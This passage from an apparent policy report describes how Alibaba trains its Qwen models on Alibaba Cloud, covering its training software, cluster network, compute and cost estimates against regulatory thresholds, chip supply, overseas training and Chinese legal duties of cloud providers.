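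Neither case shows that the developer rents machines from Alibaba. A cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model without the developer's help. Alibaba would then know how much its customers use the rival's model, but nothing about how the rival trained it. Alibaba could screen a rival's training runs only if the rival ran them on machines rented from Alibaba.

Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot and disclosed in 2024 that it had bought roughly a third of the company. This minority stake does not make Moonshot a consolidated subsidiary, so anything Moonshot spends on Alibaba Cloud would count as outside revenue, as with Ant. The 78% of cloud revenue classed as outside can therefore include payments from companies whose success also benefits Alibaba as a shareholder.

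## How a Qwen model is trained on Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, its flagship model of September 2025, with software from its own cloud platform, and it offers some of the same tools to paying customers. Its account of the model omits the type and number of chips used, so outsiders must estimate the size of a Qwen training run from the model's design and the amount of text it was trained on. By this method, the largest open-weight Qwen3 model took about 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the flagships of 2026 probably took several times as much. At market rental rates, the open-weight model would cost about $7 million to train and the 2026 flagships a few tens of millions, which is very little compared with Alibaba's spending on data centers.

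### From data to a running job

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers collected about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects for the Qwen3 models, which Alibaba released in April 2025. They used an earlier Qwen model to extract text from scanned documents and others to write textbooks, questions with answers, and computer code. Some of the computing for a new model therefore happens before its training starts.

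The developers trained the model on the data in three stages. They first used more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion tokens with more science, mathematics and code, and finally a smaller set of long documents.

Engineers submit training jobs through PAI (Platform for AI), Alibaba Cloud's set of tools for building models. PAI's training service, Deep Learning Containers (DLC), accepts a job from a web page, a typed command or another program. The engineer specifies the software framework, the type of machine and the programs the job needs. According to Alibaba Cloud, DLC then obtains the servers and configures them automatically.

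The engineer also attaches the training data, which appears as an ordinary folder on every server. Alibaba Cloud lets users choose a particular version of a dataset and make it read-only so that a job cannot alter it by mistake. For large jobs, the files can be stored in a system that many servers read at once.

Large jobs run on Lingjun, Alibaba Cloud's service for large clusters of AI chips. Lingjun supports networks of up to 100,000 chips and single jobs that use on the order of 10,000, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Intelligent Computing Lingjun Overview*. Outside customers have to apply to Alibaba's sales staff for capacity.

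DLC can use a tool called SanityCheck to test the servers before a job begins and set aside any faulty ones. One faulty server among a thousand can stop or slow the whole job, because the chips depend on one another's results.

### Keeping thousands of chips in step

Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest open-weight Qwen3 model, has 235 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 470 gigabytes, while a typical AI chip of that period had 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory than the parameters alone, so engineers divide the model among many chips. They also run many copies of the divided model and train each copy on different text.

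Training then repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. Each copy of the model reads a batch of text and predicts the next token at every position. The chips measure the errors and calculate gradients, which show how each parameter should change to reduce them. The copies exchange and average their gradients so that they all make the same update. No copy can start the next batch until the slowest one has finished.

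Model FLOP utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization of 15% to 35% for the main training of Chinese models on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections.

Alibaba raised utilization by 30% between Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*. The gain is relative, so a rise from 25% to 32.5% would count as 30%. Alibaba credited PAI-FlashMoE, software that divides a model's layers among groups of chips and schedules their work so that fewer chips sit idle. Another method tripled the speed at which the cluster could process very long texts during training.

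### The network between the chips

*Alibaba HPN*, a 2024 paper by Qian, Xi and colleagues, describes an Alibaba training cluster in more detail than any other public source. It covers the design of the cluster's network, called High-Performance Network (HPN), which Alibaba had been using for more than eight months when the paper was presented at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks.

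Ordinary cloud servers handle many small connections, which add up to a fairly steady load. In training, each server has only a few connections. They carry almost no data while the chips calculate, and then every chip sends data at once, at up to 400 gigabits a second.

The usual way of spreading traffic works poorly for this pattern. When several routes lead to the same place, a switch picks one for each connection by applying a fixed formula to its addresses. This fills the routes evenly when there are many thousands of small connections, but with a handful of huge ones, two may land on the same route while another stays empty. If switches further along use similar formulas, they can repeat and worsen the imbalance. One crowded cable can then delay the entire job, since all the chips have to wait for the last gradients.

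Network failures are the other difficulty. In a conventional data center, each server connects to the rest of the network through one switch, usually at the top of its rack. If that switch breaks, the server loses its connection and the training job stops. Qian and colleagues found that about 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month. At that rate, a job with 3,000 such links would lose one or two in a typical month.

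HPN connects every server to two switches instead. Each server contains eight AI chips, and each chip has its own network card with two ports of 200 gigabits a second. The ports lead to different switches, so if one switch or cable fails, the chip can still send and receive data at half speed through the other.

The two sets of switches form separate networks, or "planes", and data that enters one plane stays in it until it reaches its destination. Switches therefore have to choose a route at fewer points, which makes big connections less likely to collide.

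A segment is a group of servers that share the same first layer of switches. In HPN, a segment has 128 working servers, or 1,024 chips, plus eight spare servers. The first chip of every server connects to one pair of switches, the second chip to another pair, and so on. Much of the data exchanged during training travels between chips in matching positions, and within a segment it passes through only one switch.

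A second layer of switches joins 15 segments into a pod of 15,360 chips, about as many as one of Alibaba's data center buildings could power. Older designs needed three layers for a cluster of this size. A run on 10,000 chips would take up about ten segments and fit in one pod, but about 96% of the training jobs on Alibaba's clusters needed no more than roughly 1,000 chips, so each could fit in a single segment.

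A third network layer connects the pods, but it has one-fifteenth as much capacity, so a job that spans two pods has to keep most of its traffic within each pod. Engineers can do this by putting the model's earlier layers in one pod and its later layers in the other, because the data passed between layers is small compared with the gradients.

Qian and colleagues measured the benefit on a real training job with more than 2,300 chips. The job had spanned 19 segments in Alibaba's previous network but needed only three in HPN. Training became 14.9% faster, enough to shorten a 16-day run to about 14 days. *HPN*, a later article in a Chinese journal, also gives a gain of more than 14.9%. The comparison is with Alibaba's previous network, so it does not show how HPN performs against other companies' designs.

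This version was HPN 7.0, according to China Daily (2024). Forrester reported that Alibaba presented the successor, HPN 8.0, and a new generation of servers at its Apsara conference in September 2025. HPN 7.0 clusters remained in use, and in slides from March 2026 Alibaba Cloud (2026) discussed how to connect ten of them, because AI traffic increasingly crosses from one cluster to another. It also reported that a common method of keeping customers' traffic separate slowed training on about 1,000 chips by 1%.

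Alibaba has since added a second kind of network, UPN512, for the shortest distances. HPN links servers across a building, while UPN512 links chips closely enough that they can work almost like one large machine. Alibaba Cloud Infrastructure's *How Alibaba’s UPN512 Redefines AI Scale‑Up Networking with Optical Interconnects* presents it as a response to mixture-of-experts models. Qwen's flagships are models of this type, and the parts that work on a token are often on different chips.

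### Checkpoints and failures

Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to resume training, because a broken chip or a software crash can stop a job even if each server is connected to two switches. A checkpoint for a model with 235 billion parameters can take up several terabytes because it includes both the parameters and a history of recent changes to each one.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes more time. Alibaba's customers typically saved one every two to four hours, according to Qian and colleagues, so a failure would destroy one to two hours of work on average. On 10,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, that loss would cost $20,000 to $40,000, plus the cost of the time needed to restart.

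PAI automates much of the recovery. According to Alibaba Cloud, a program called AIMaster monitors the job and restarts it after a failure, and another tool, EasyCKPT, saves and reloads checkpoints. Lingjun carries storage traffic separately from the traffic between chips, so saving a checkpoint does not delay the exchange of gradients.

In its overview of Lingjun, Alibaba Cloud claims to detect more than 98% of failures and to recover within minutes. It also claims that training models with trillions of parameters can make useful progress more than 99% of the time. In a two-week run, the remaining 1% would be a little over three hours. These are the company's own figures for its product and do not describe a particular Qwen run.

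Alibaba said that Qwen3-Max's training lost one-fifth as much time to hardware failures as Qwen2.5-Max's, but gave no absolute figure. The reduction came from SanityCheck, faster checkpoints and better scheduling. The run also had no "loss spikes", which are sudden jumps in the model's error that can force engineers to return to an earlier checkpoint even when all the machines are working.

A developer can also stop training, copy a checkpoint to another cluster and continue there. An authority that wanted the total FLOP used to train a model would have to add up the work done on every cluster.

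### Reinforcement learning and release

The main phase of training produces a model that is good at continuing text but not yet at following instructions or solving long problems. Reinforcement learning improves these abilities. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

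Yang, Li and colleagues used only 3,995 problems with checkable answers for one stage of Qwen3's reinforcement learning. Over 170 rounds of updates, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1 out of 100.

Reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently than the main phase does. The model writes its answers one token at a time, and the software may have to wait for the longest answer before it can update the parameters. Denain and Wu therefore assumed much lower utilization for it. This phase also resembles inference, since the chips spend much of their time producing answers.

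Alibaba has expanded this phase for its newer models. When it launched Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, Alibaba (2026) attributed part of the model's improvement to more reinforcement learning tasks and more compute for them, but did not say how much compute.

After training Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba offered it to paying developers first and published its weights within a week. The public version handles only text and does not support the full million-token input of the paid service, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba could therefore still sell features through its cloud that the free download lacked.

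### What Alibaba discloses about the hardware

Alibaba has confirmed that it used PAI software to train Qwen3-Max. In its account of the model, Alibaba mentions PAI-FlashMoE, SanityCheck and "ultra-large-scale clusters", but does not say which chips it used, how many there were, which data center housed them or how long the run took.

It is reasonable to infer that the model was trained on Lingjun, using HPN. SanityCheck is a feature of the DLC service, which sends large jobs to Lingjun, and Lingjun uses HPN. Alibaba was also running HPN clusters well before the Qwen3 generation. The inference could still be wrong for any particular model, because Alibaba's engineers could use the same software on other machines, including rented ones.

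Two other documents are relevant but do not settle the question. Alibaba Cloud's *Use cases* for Lingjun lists M6 and PLUG, which Alibaba developed before Qwen, among the models the service can train. This suggests that Alibaba's own laboratories were early users. ChatLearn's *Distributed Execution*, a user guide to an Alibaba tool for reinforcement learning, explains how to run jobs through DLC but does not describe how Alibaba trained Qwen.

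The Qwen3 report gives chip-hours for one small experiment, which compared two ways of improving a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours, while learning from a larger Qwen model took 1,800 and produced better results. The report doesn't give chip-hours for the main training of the 235-billion-parameter model, which would have taken millions.

Alibaba's disclosures have also become less useful for estimating compute. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, Alibaba published the number of training tokens and the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process each token. For Qwen3-Max, it gave the number of tokens (again 36 trillion) and a total of more than 1 trillion parameters, but not how many are active. The launch announcement for Qwen3.8-Max gave 95 billion active parameters but no token count. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*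 (Deutscher, 2026) also gives no token count for Qwen4-Max.

### How much compute a run takes

Researchers estimate the compute for the main phase of training with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, every active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating the gradients takes roughly 4 more, for a total of about 6. Inactive parameters do not count, because the chips do no arithmetic with them for that token.

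Qwen3-235B-A22B has 22 billion active parameters, as listed in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The calculation is:

6 × (22 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (36 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Suppose Alibaba used 10,000 chips that can each perform 990 trillion operations a second, about the speed of an H800. At 40% utilization, the cluster would perform 3.96 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second and finish in about 14 days. At the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assumed, it would take 16 to 37 days.

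For comparison, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold later that year in a law on frontier models.

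The training compute of Qwen3-235B-A22B is about half the European threshold and one-twentieth of the American one. Qwen3-Max, trained on 36 trillion tokens, would pass the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if it had more than about 46 billion active parameters. If the active share of its parameters were the same as in Qwen3-235B-A22B, it would have at least 94 billion active parameters and would have taken about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train.

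For the 2026 models in the table, the compute column is based on the assumption that Alibaba again used 36 trillion tokens. The last two columns, which give the number of tokens at which each model would reach the thresholds, do not depend on this assumption.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | Compute with 36 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Tokens to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (trillion) | Tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (trillion) |
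|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 22 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 76 | 758 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (2026) | 17 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 98 | 980 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 95 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 18 | 175 |
| Qwen4-Max (2026) | 71 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 23 | 235 |

Both 2026 flagships probably took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Alibaba would have had to use far less text than it used for Qwen3 to stay below that. The models probably did not reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would have required about five to seven times as much text as Qwen3.

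The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which could change this. For Qwen3.8-Max to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with 36 trillion tokens, reinforcement learning would have to take almost four times as much compute as the main phase. That would be a lot, but it cannot be ruled out without figures from Alibaba.

A newer flagship does not always need more compute. Qwen4-Max uses a quarter fewer parameters for each token than Qwen3.8-Max, so the same amount of text takes a quarter less compute. According to Deutscher, Alibaba also added 328 billion parameters that store the results of common calculations. The table leaves out these parameters because looking up a stored result takes very little arithmetic.

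Some other developers passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP much earlier. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and projected that about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027. If the estimates for Qwen are right, a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would exclude a model close to the frontier, while a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would cover the flagships but not the popular smaller models.

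### What a run costs

Denain and Wu assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800. At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, the main training of Qwen3-235B-A22B would take 3.3 million chip-hours and cost about $6.7 million. Under Denain and Wu's least favorable assumptions, 15% utilization and $3 an hour, it would cost about $27 million.

Assuming 36 trillion tokens and the same $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, training Qwen3.8-Max would take 14.4 million chip-hours and cost about $29 million. That is roughly 200 million yuan, or 0.4% of Alibaba's capital expenditure in July–September 2026.

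Alibaba has to buy a whole cluster even if a run occupies it for only two months, so the capital expenditure differs from the rent. But counting the full purchase leads to a similar conclusion. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, 10,000 chips would cost $400 million, or about 2.7 billion yuan. That is 1% of Alibaba's capital expenditure since the start of 2025, and the cluster could train several large models a year.

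The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Developers first run many smaller experiments, and they never release some of the models they train. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their costs when they listed their shares.

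If the final run accounted for a similar share of research spending at Alibaba, a $29 million run would imply a total of about $130 million to $300 million, or up to 2 billion yuan. Alibaba's capital expenditure in the four quarters to September 2026 was about 170 billion yuan. The estimate covers only one flagship, and Alibaba also trains smaller language models and models for images, audio and video. Even if all this work cost ten times as much as the estimate, it would equal about an eighth of the year's capital expenditure. Most of the new capacity is therefore probably for other uses, chiefly outside customers and inference.

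## Where the chips come from and where they stand

Alibaba probably owns enough AI chips to train a Qwen flagship, but outsiders cannot confirm that it trained every Qwen model on its own machines. Until recently, it relied mainly on chips from outside suppliers. Wu says Alibaba is now training the next Qwen on chips from T-Head, its own chip design unit. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba was also training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers run by other companies. Alibaba leases some of its data center space in China too. The location of a training run therefore affects who could inspect or stop it.

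### Nvidia chips bought before 2026

The United States began restricting exports of leading AI chips to China in October 2022. The restrictions applied to new shipments, so Alibaba could keep using chips it already had. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips to stay within the limits. The United States restricted those too in October 2023.

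In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia chips, about 100,000 A800s, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. The US export restrictions of October 2023 came before the second batch was due. The newspaper did not give separate figures for each company.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had plenty of fast memory but only about 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, so it was useful for inference but poor for training. The table compares these chips with the H200, which the United States began licensing for China in 2026, and T-Head's newest chip, the V900. The last column shows how long the main training of Qwen3.8-Max would take on 10,000 of each chip, again assuming 36 trillion tokens and 40% utilization.

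| Chip | Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Connection to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Time for 10,000 chips to train Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 80 | 400 | 190 days |
| Nvidia H800 | 990 | 80 | 400 | 60 days |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 900 | 400 days |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 141 | 900 | 60 days |
| T-Head V900 | no figure | 216 | 1,200 | unknown |

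If the four companies had split the 2023 order equally, Alibaba would have received 25,000 A800s. Those chips alone could have completed Qwen3.8-Max's main training in about two and a half months, so Alibaba may not have needed to rent chips abroad to train a flagship model. But it also needed chips for experiments and customers, and newer chips would have done the same work faster.

Alibaba also bought Nvidia's H20 chips, but the number is unknown. The Information, a US technology publication, reported in April 2025 that Chinese companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth in three months. That month the United States began requiring a license for the H20, and Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter. The US government allowed sales again in the summer, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip,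 citing security concerns.

### Whether Alibaba received any H200s

The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering applications case by case.

The US Commerce Department licensed the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies applied to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Some approvals were for AMD's MI325X, a competitor to Nvidia's H200, so Alibaba's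 75,000 may not all have been Nvidia chips.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that more than 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Alibaba is on that list. But four listed companies received 31% of the approvals, which matches his figure. Approvals only allow sales, and far fewer chips had arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

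By then, the Chinese government was the main obstacle. It wanted to protect China's chip industry, but the country's AI companies were short of computing power. That month officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

Each company had to tell the authorities how many chips it wanted and why. *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026), a Korean article that also draws on The Information, reports that each company could use the chips only for training and had to use Chinese chips for inference. The authorities were in effect asking what the compute was for, which is also a question in customer screening, but they asked the developer directly and before the purchase.

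The first known deliveries went to two of Alibaba's competitors. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, and a few other companies were expected to receive similar batches, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Chinese officials wanted companies to keep the rest of their H200s outside the mainland and allowed them to ship the chips to Hong Kong.

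By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two unnamed people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes that the city does not have enough power to run them. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, they would need about 0.9 to 1.2 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of the city's peak electricity demand.

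Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

If an H200 costs about $30,000, Nvidia's sales that quarter would amount to 80,000 chips, and the estimated 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth $18 billion. Most of the stockpile may therefore still belong to Nvidia or its distributors, or the estimate may be too high.

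Alibaba may have received a batch of Nvidia H200s. Reuters reported in November that "several" major Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, which suggests at least one recipient besides ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba had permission in principle from both governments, and Nvidia sold enough H200s for about eight such batches. But the report did not name Alibaba, so there is no direct evidence that it received any.

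Even a single batch would matter for Qwen, since 10,000 H200s could do the main training of Qwen3.8-Max in about two months, but the same chips would add little to the capacity Alibaba rents to customers.

### T-Head's Zhenwu chips

T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026. These were probably all older models than the Zhenwu M890, which Alibaba did not launch until May, so the total doesn't show how many M890s Alibaba has.

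Alibaba sells access to the M890 in "supernodes", large servers whose chips are connected closely enough to work almost as one machine. T-Head was already offering Zhenwu supernodes through the public cloud in July 2026, according to Wang's *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (2026). 饶 reported that the M890 version followed in August and can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters. That is enough for inference with Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, but the claim doesn't cover training.

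T-Head also published the software that programmers use to run models on its chips. Most AI software is written for Nvidia hardware, and adapting it can take months, so open code may help T-Head win customers. It also makes it easier for anyone who rents a supernode to measure how fast the machine runs a known model and compare the result with Nvidia's chips.

Alibaba presented the V900 on September 22, 2026. *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that it is about three times as fast as the M890. Wu called it the most powerful AI chip in China. Both claims come from the company. Alibaba did not even publish a theoretical speed in FLOPS, according to *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (Downing, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate how long a V900 cluster would take to train a model or check Wu's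 comparison with other Chinese chips.

T-Head's specification sheet gives the V900's memory and connection speed, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). Both figures are higher than the H200's. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Qwen4-Max would fit on 12 V900s or 18 H200s. More memory lets engineers divide a model among fewer chips, but it doesn't make the arithmetic faster.

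The V900 can also calculate with numbers as short as 4 bits. Short numbers take less memory and are faster to process, but training usually needs more precision, at least for some steps. If Alibaba measured the threefold improvement with 4-bit numbers, the gain may be smaller in training.

Wu said a single cluster could contain up to 500,000 V900s. This is a design limit, and no such cluster exists yet because mass production of the chip is due to begin in the first quarter of 2027. A cluster of that size would hold more than 30 times as many chips as one pod of the HPN network that Alibaba described in 2024. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, it would need 0.75 to 1 gigawatt of power.

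### Training Qwen on Zhenwu chips

On November 19, 2026, Wu told investors that Alibaba was using T-Head's chips to train the next generation of Qwen. He expected the chips to fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global. Bailian, Alibaba's platform for paid access to its models, also runs inference on Chinese-made chips, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026).

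Wu spoke three days after Qwen4-Max launched, so the "next generation" presumably means its successor. His forecast for 2027 suggests that T-Head's chips could not yet handle the largest runs without difficulty. Alibaba may be using them for smaller models, for experiments or for reinforcement learning, which resembles inference, while doing the main training of its biggest models on Nvidia chips. Wu did not say how much of the training runs on each type of chip.

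The claim is still plausible. The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had been training smaller models on its own chips since early that year, and larger models would be a natural next step. Mass production of the V900 has not begun, so most of this training must be running on the M890 and older chips, unless Alibaba has an unusually large number of V900 samples.

No outside measurement confirms how well these chips train a model. DoNews reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 runs on M890s, which is evidence that the chips can serve a very large model, but training is harder because one slow or broken chip can delay thousands of others. Useful evidence would include the number of Zhenwu chips in a completed training run, their utilization and the time lost to failures. Alibaba gave only relative improvements for Qwen3-Max, so it may not publish these figures for the next model either.

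### How many chips T-Head can supply

T-Head designs chips but depends on other companies to manufacture them. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, had made an earlier Alibaba AI chip, and that a Chinese manufacturer was making a newer one. US export controls keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. They can use older machines instead, but this generally takes more steps and produces more faulty chips. Since December 2024, the United States has also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in most leading AI chips.

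Wu expects T-Head's supply to grow in 2027 and 2028 but has warned of uncertainty in the supply chain, 饶 reported. Alibaba has not published a production target that would show how quickly T-Head can replace Nvidia. If production falls short, Wu's promise to give Qwen first choice of T-Head's best chips would leave fewer for outside customers.

Alibaba has a financial reason to switch even if Nvidia resumes deliveries. Wu expects the profit margins of its cloud and AI businesses to improve significantly by 2028 as it buys fewer chips from outside suppliers. A less powerful chip can be worth using if it is cheap enough, but Alibaba then needs more chips, and more power and space to run them.

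### Training in other companies' data centers abroad

The main evidence that Alibaba has trained models on chips it does not own is a Financial Times report from November 2025. It said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centers across Southeast Asia to get access to Nvidia chips, and that this practice had increased after the United States restricted the H20 that April. Chinese companies typically leased capacity in data centers owned and operated by non-Chinese companies. The report relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter and did not say which Qwen models Alibaba had trained there.

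US export rules gave Alibaba a reason to rent chips. It already had its own data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries in the region, but since 2023 the United States had required a license to send leading AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even at their foreign sites. A Singaporean or Malaysian company could obtain the chips and rent them to Alibaba.

Distance is not much of an obstacle to training Qwen models abroad. The 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3 would take up roughly 140 terabytes as plain text, at about four bytes per token, and Alibaba could send them abroad in a day and a half over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A finished model with 2.4 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about an hour to send back. Engineers in Hangzhou could manage the training remotely. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad matter more for later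 training on customers' private data.

Alibaba's own statements neither confirm nor rule out such training. In November 2026, Wu warned that new rules would affect the company's data center plans in China and abroad, but he was talking about future capacity. In the remarks that Rao and Chan reported, he did not mention where Alibaba had trained earlier models. He said Alibaba had relied on chips bought from outside suppliers, which suggests that it owned most of its capacity, but even a small rented share could have been enough for an entire training run.

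Tencent was more open about its dependence on foreign capacity. Lau, its president, said everyone would have less advanced compute, regardless of when they began leasing or building outside China. Chan reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centers could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The estimate is for the whole country and doesn't include a figure for Alibaba. It also predates the November 2026 US rule that now requires a license for large data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

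If the rule works as intended, renting chips abroad will become much harder, and Alibaba will have to train more of its models in China. The rule would not affect models already trained abroad, because Alibaba can copy their weights to China.

### Leased buildings in China

Alibaba has built large data centers of its own, but it also leases space from specialist operators, so chips it owns may sit in buildings it doesn't own. One of these operators is GDS, a Chinese company listed in New York and Hong Kong. Alibaba has long been one of its largest customers.

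In a typical lease, the data center operator provides the building, electricity, cooling and security, and the cloud company installs and controls its own servers. The operator can measure how much power the cloud company uses and see who enters the building, but it normally cannot see which programs are running. A sudden rise in power use might mean a new training run or more requests from the cloud company's customers.

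It is unclear how much of Alibaba Cloud's space is leased. An operator's filings can show how much of its revenue or floor space depends on a customer, but not how much of the customer's space it provides. If Alibaba took up a quarter of GDS's space, for example, that could be a large or small part of Alibaba's total. To calculate the leased share, an outsider would also need the size of Alibaba's own buildings and of its leases with other operators. The number of availability zones does not help, because a zone has no fixed size.

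Leasing a data center affects Alibaba's control less than renting chips does. A landlord could cut off the power in a dispute but would have trouble singling out one training job, while a company that owns the chips can close Alibaba's account.

### Who controls each kind of capacity

In the table, a government can "reach" capacity if it can inspect the machines, shut them down or block the supply of new chips. China can give Alibaba orders wherever the machines are, because the company's headquarters and most of its business are in China. But the Chinese government cannot send inspectors into a data center in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent.

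| Kind of capacity | Who owns the chips | Who runs the building | Which governments can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in Alibaba's data centers in mainland China | Alibaba | Alibaba, or a landlord such as GDS | China directly; the United States can block new chips but not switch off old ones |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | Unclear: Chinese buyers, distributors or Nvidia | Storage companies | China controls entry to the mainland; the United States sets license conditions |
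| Zhenwu chips in Alibaba's data centers in mainland China | Alibaba | Alibaba, or a landlord such as GDS | China directly; the United States only through manufacturing equipment, memory and other supplies |
| Alibaba Cloud's data centers abroad | Mostly Alibaba | Alibaba or a local landlord | The host country directly; the United States through exports of US chips; China through Alibaba |
| Nvidia chips rented from other companies abroad | The foreign provider or its financial backers | The provider or its landlord | The host country directly; the United States through chip exports and rules on remote access; China only through Alibaba |

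## What Chinese law and Alibaba's own commitments require

Chinese law requires Alibaba to check its cloud customers' identities, keep network logs and assist the police. It also requires a security assessment before Alibaba opens a chatbot or similar AI service to the public. But no rule in force in December 2026 appears to require a cloud company to report a large AI training run, whether a customer's or its own. The main rules on generative AI also don't cover a model that Alibaba uses only internally. The state also influences Alibaba informally, most clearly over chip purchases. Alibaba has signed an industry pledge on AI safety, but by July 2026 it had not published a safety framework of its own. That month the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, gave the company a D-.

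### Duties as a cloud provider

Most of these duties come from the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. It applies to "network operators", which include companies that own or run networks or provide services through them. An amended version took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, an article by the US law firm Greenberg Traurig, the amendments changed the penalties and expanded the government's power over activities abroad that threaten China's cybersecurity, but did not alter operators' duties.

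Article 26 requires operators to obtain a user's true identity before providing certain services, and to refuse service to anyone who does not give it. According to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, these services include network access, domain names, telephone lines, publishing and instant messaging. Renting compute is not on the list, but a rented server with an internet connection probably counts as network access. Alibaba Cloud asks customers to verify their identity before they rent servers in mainland China.

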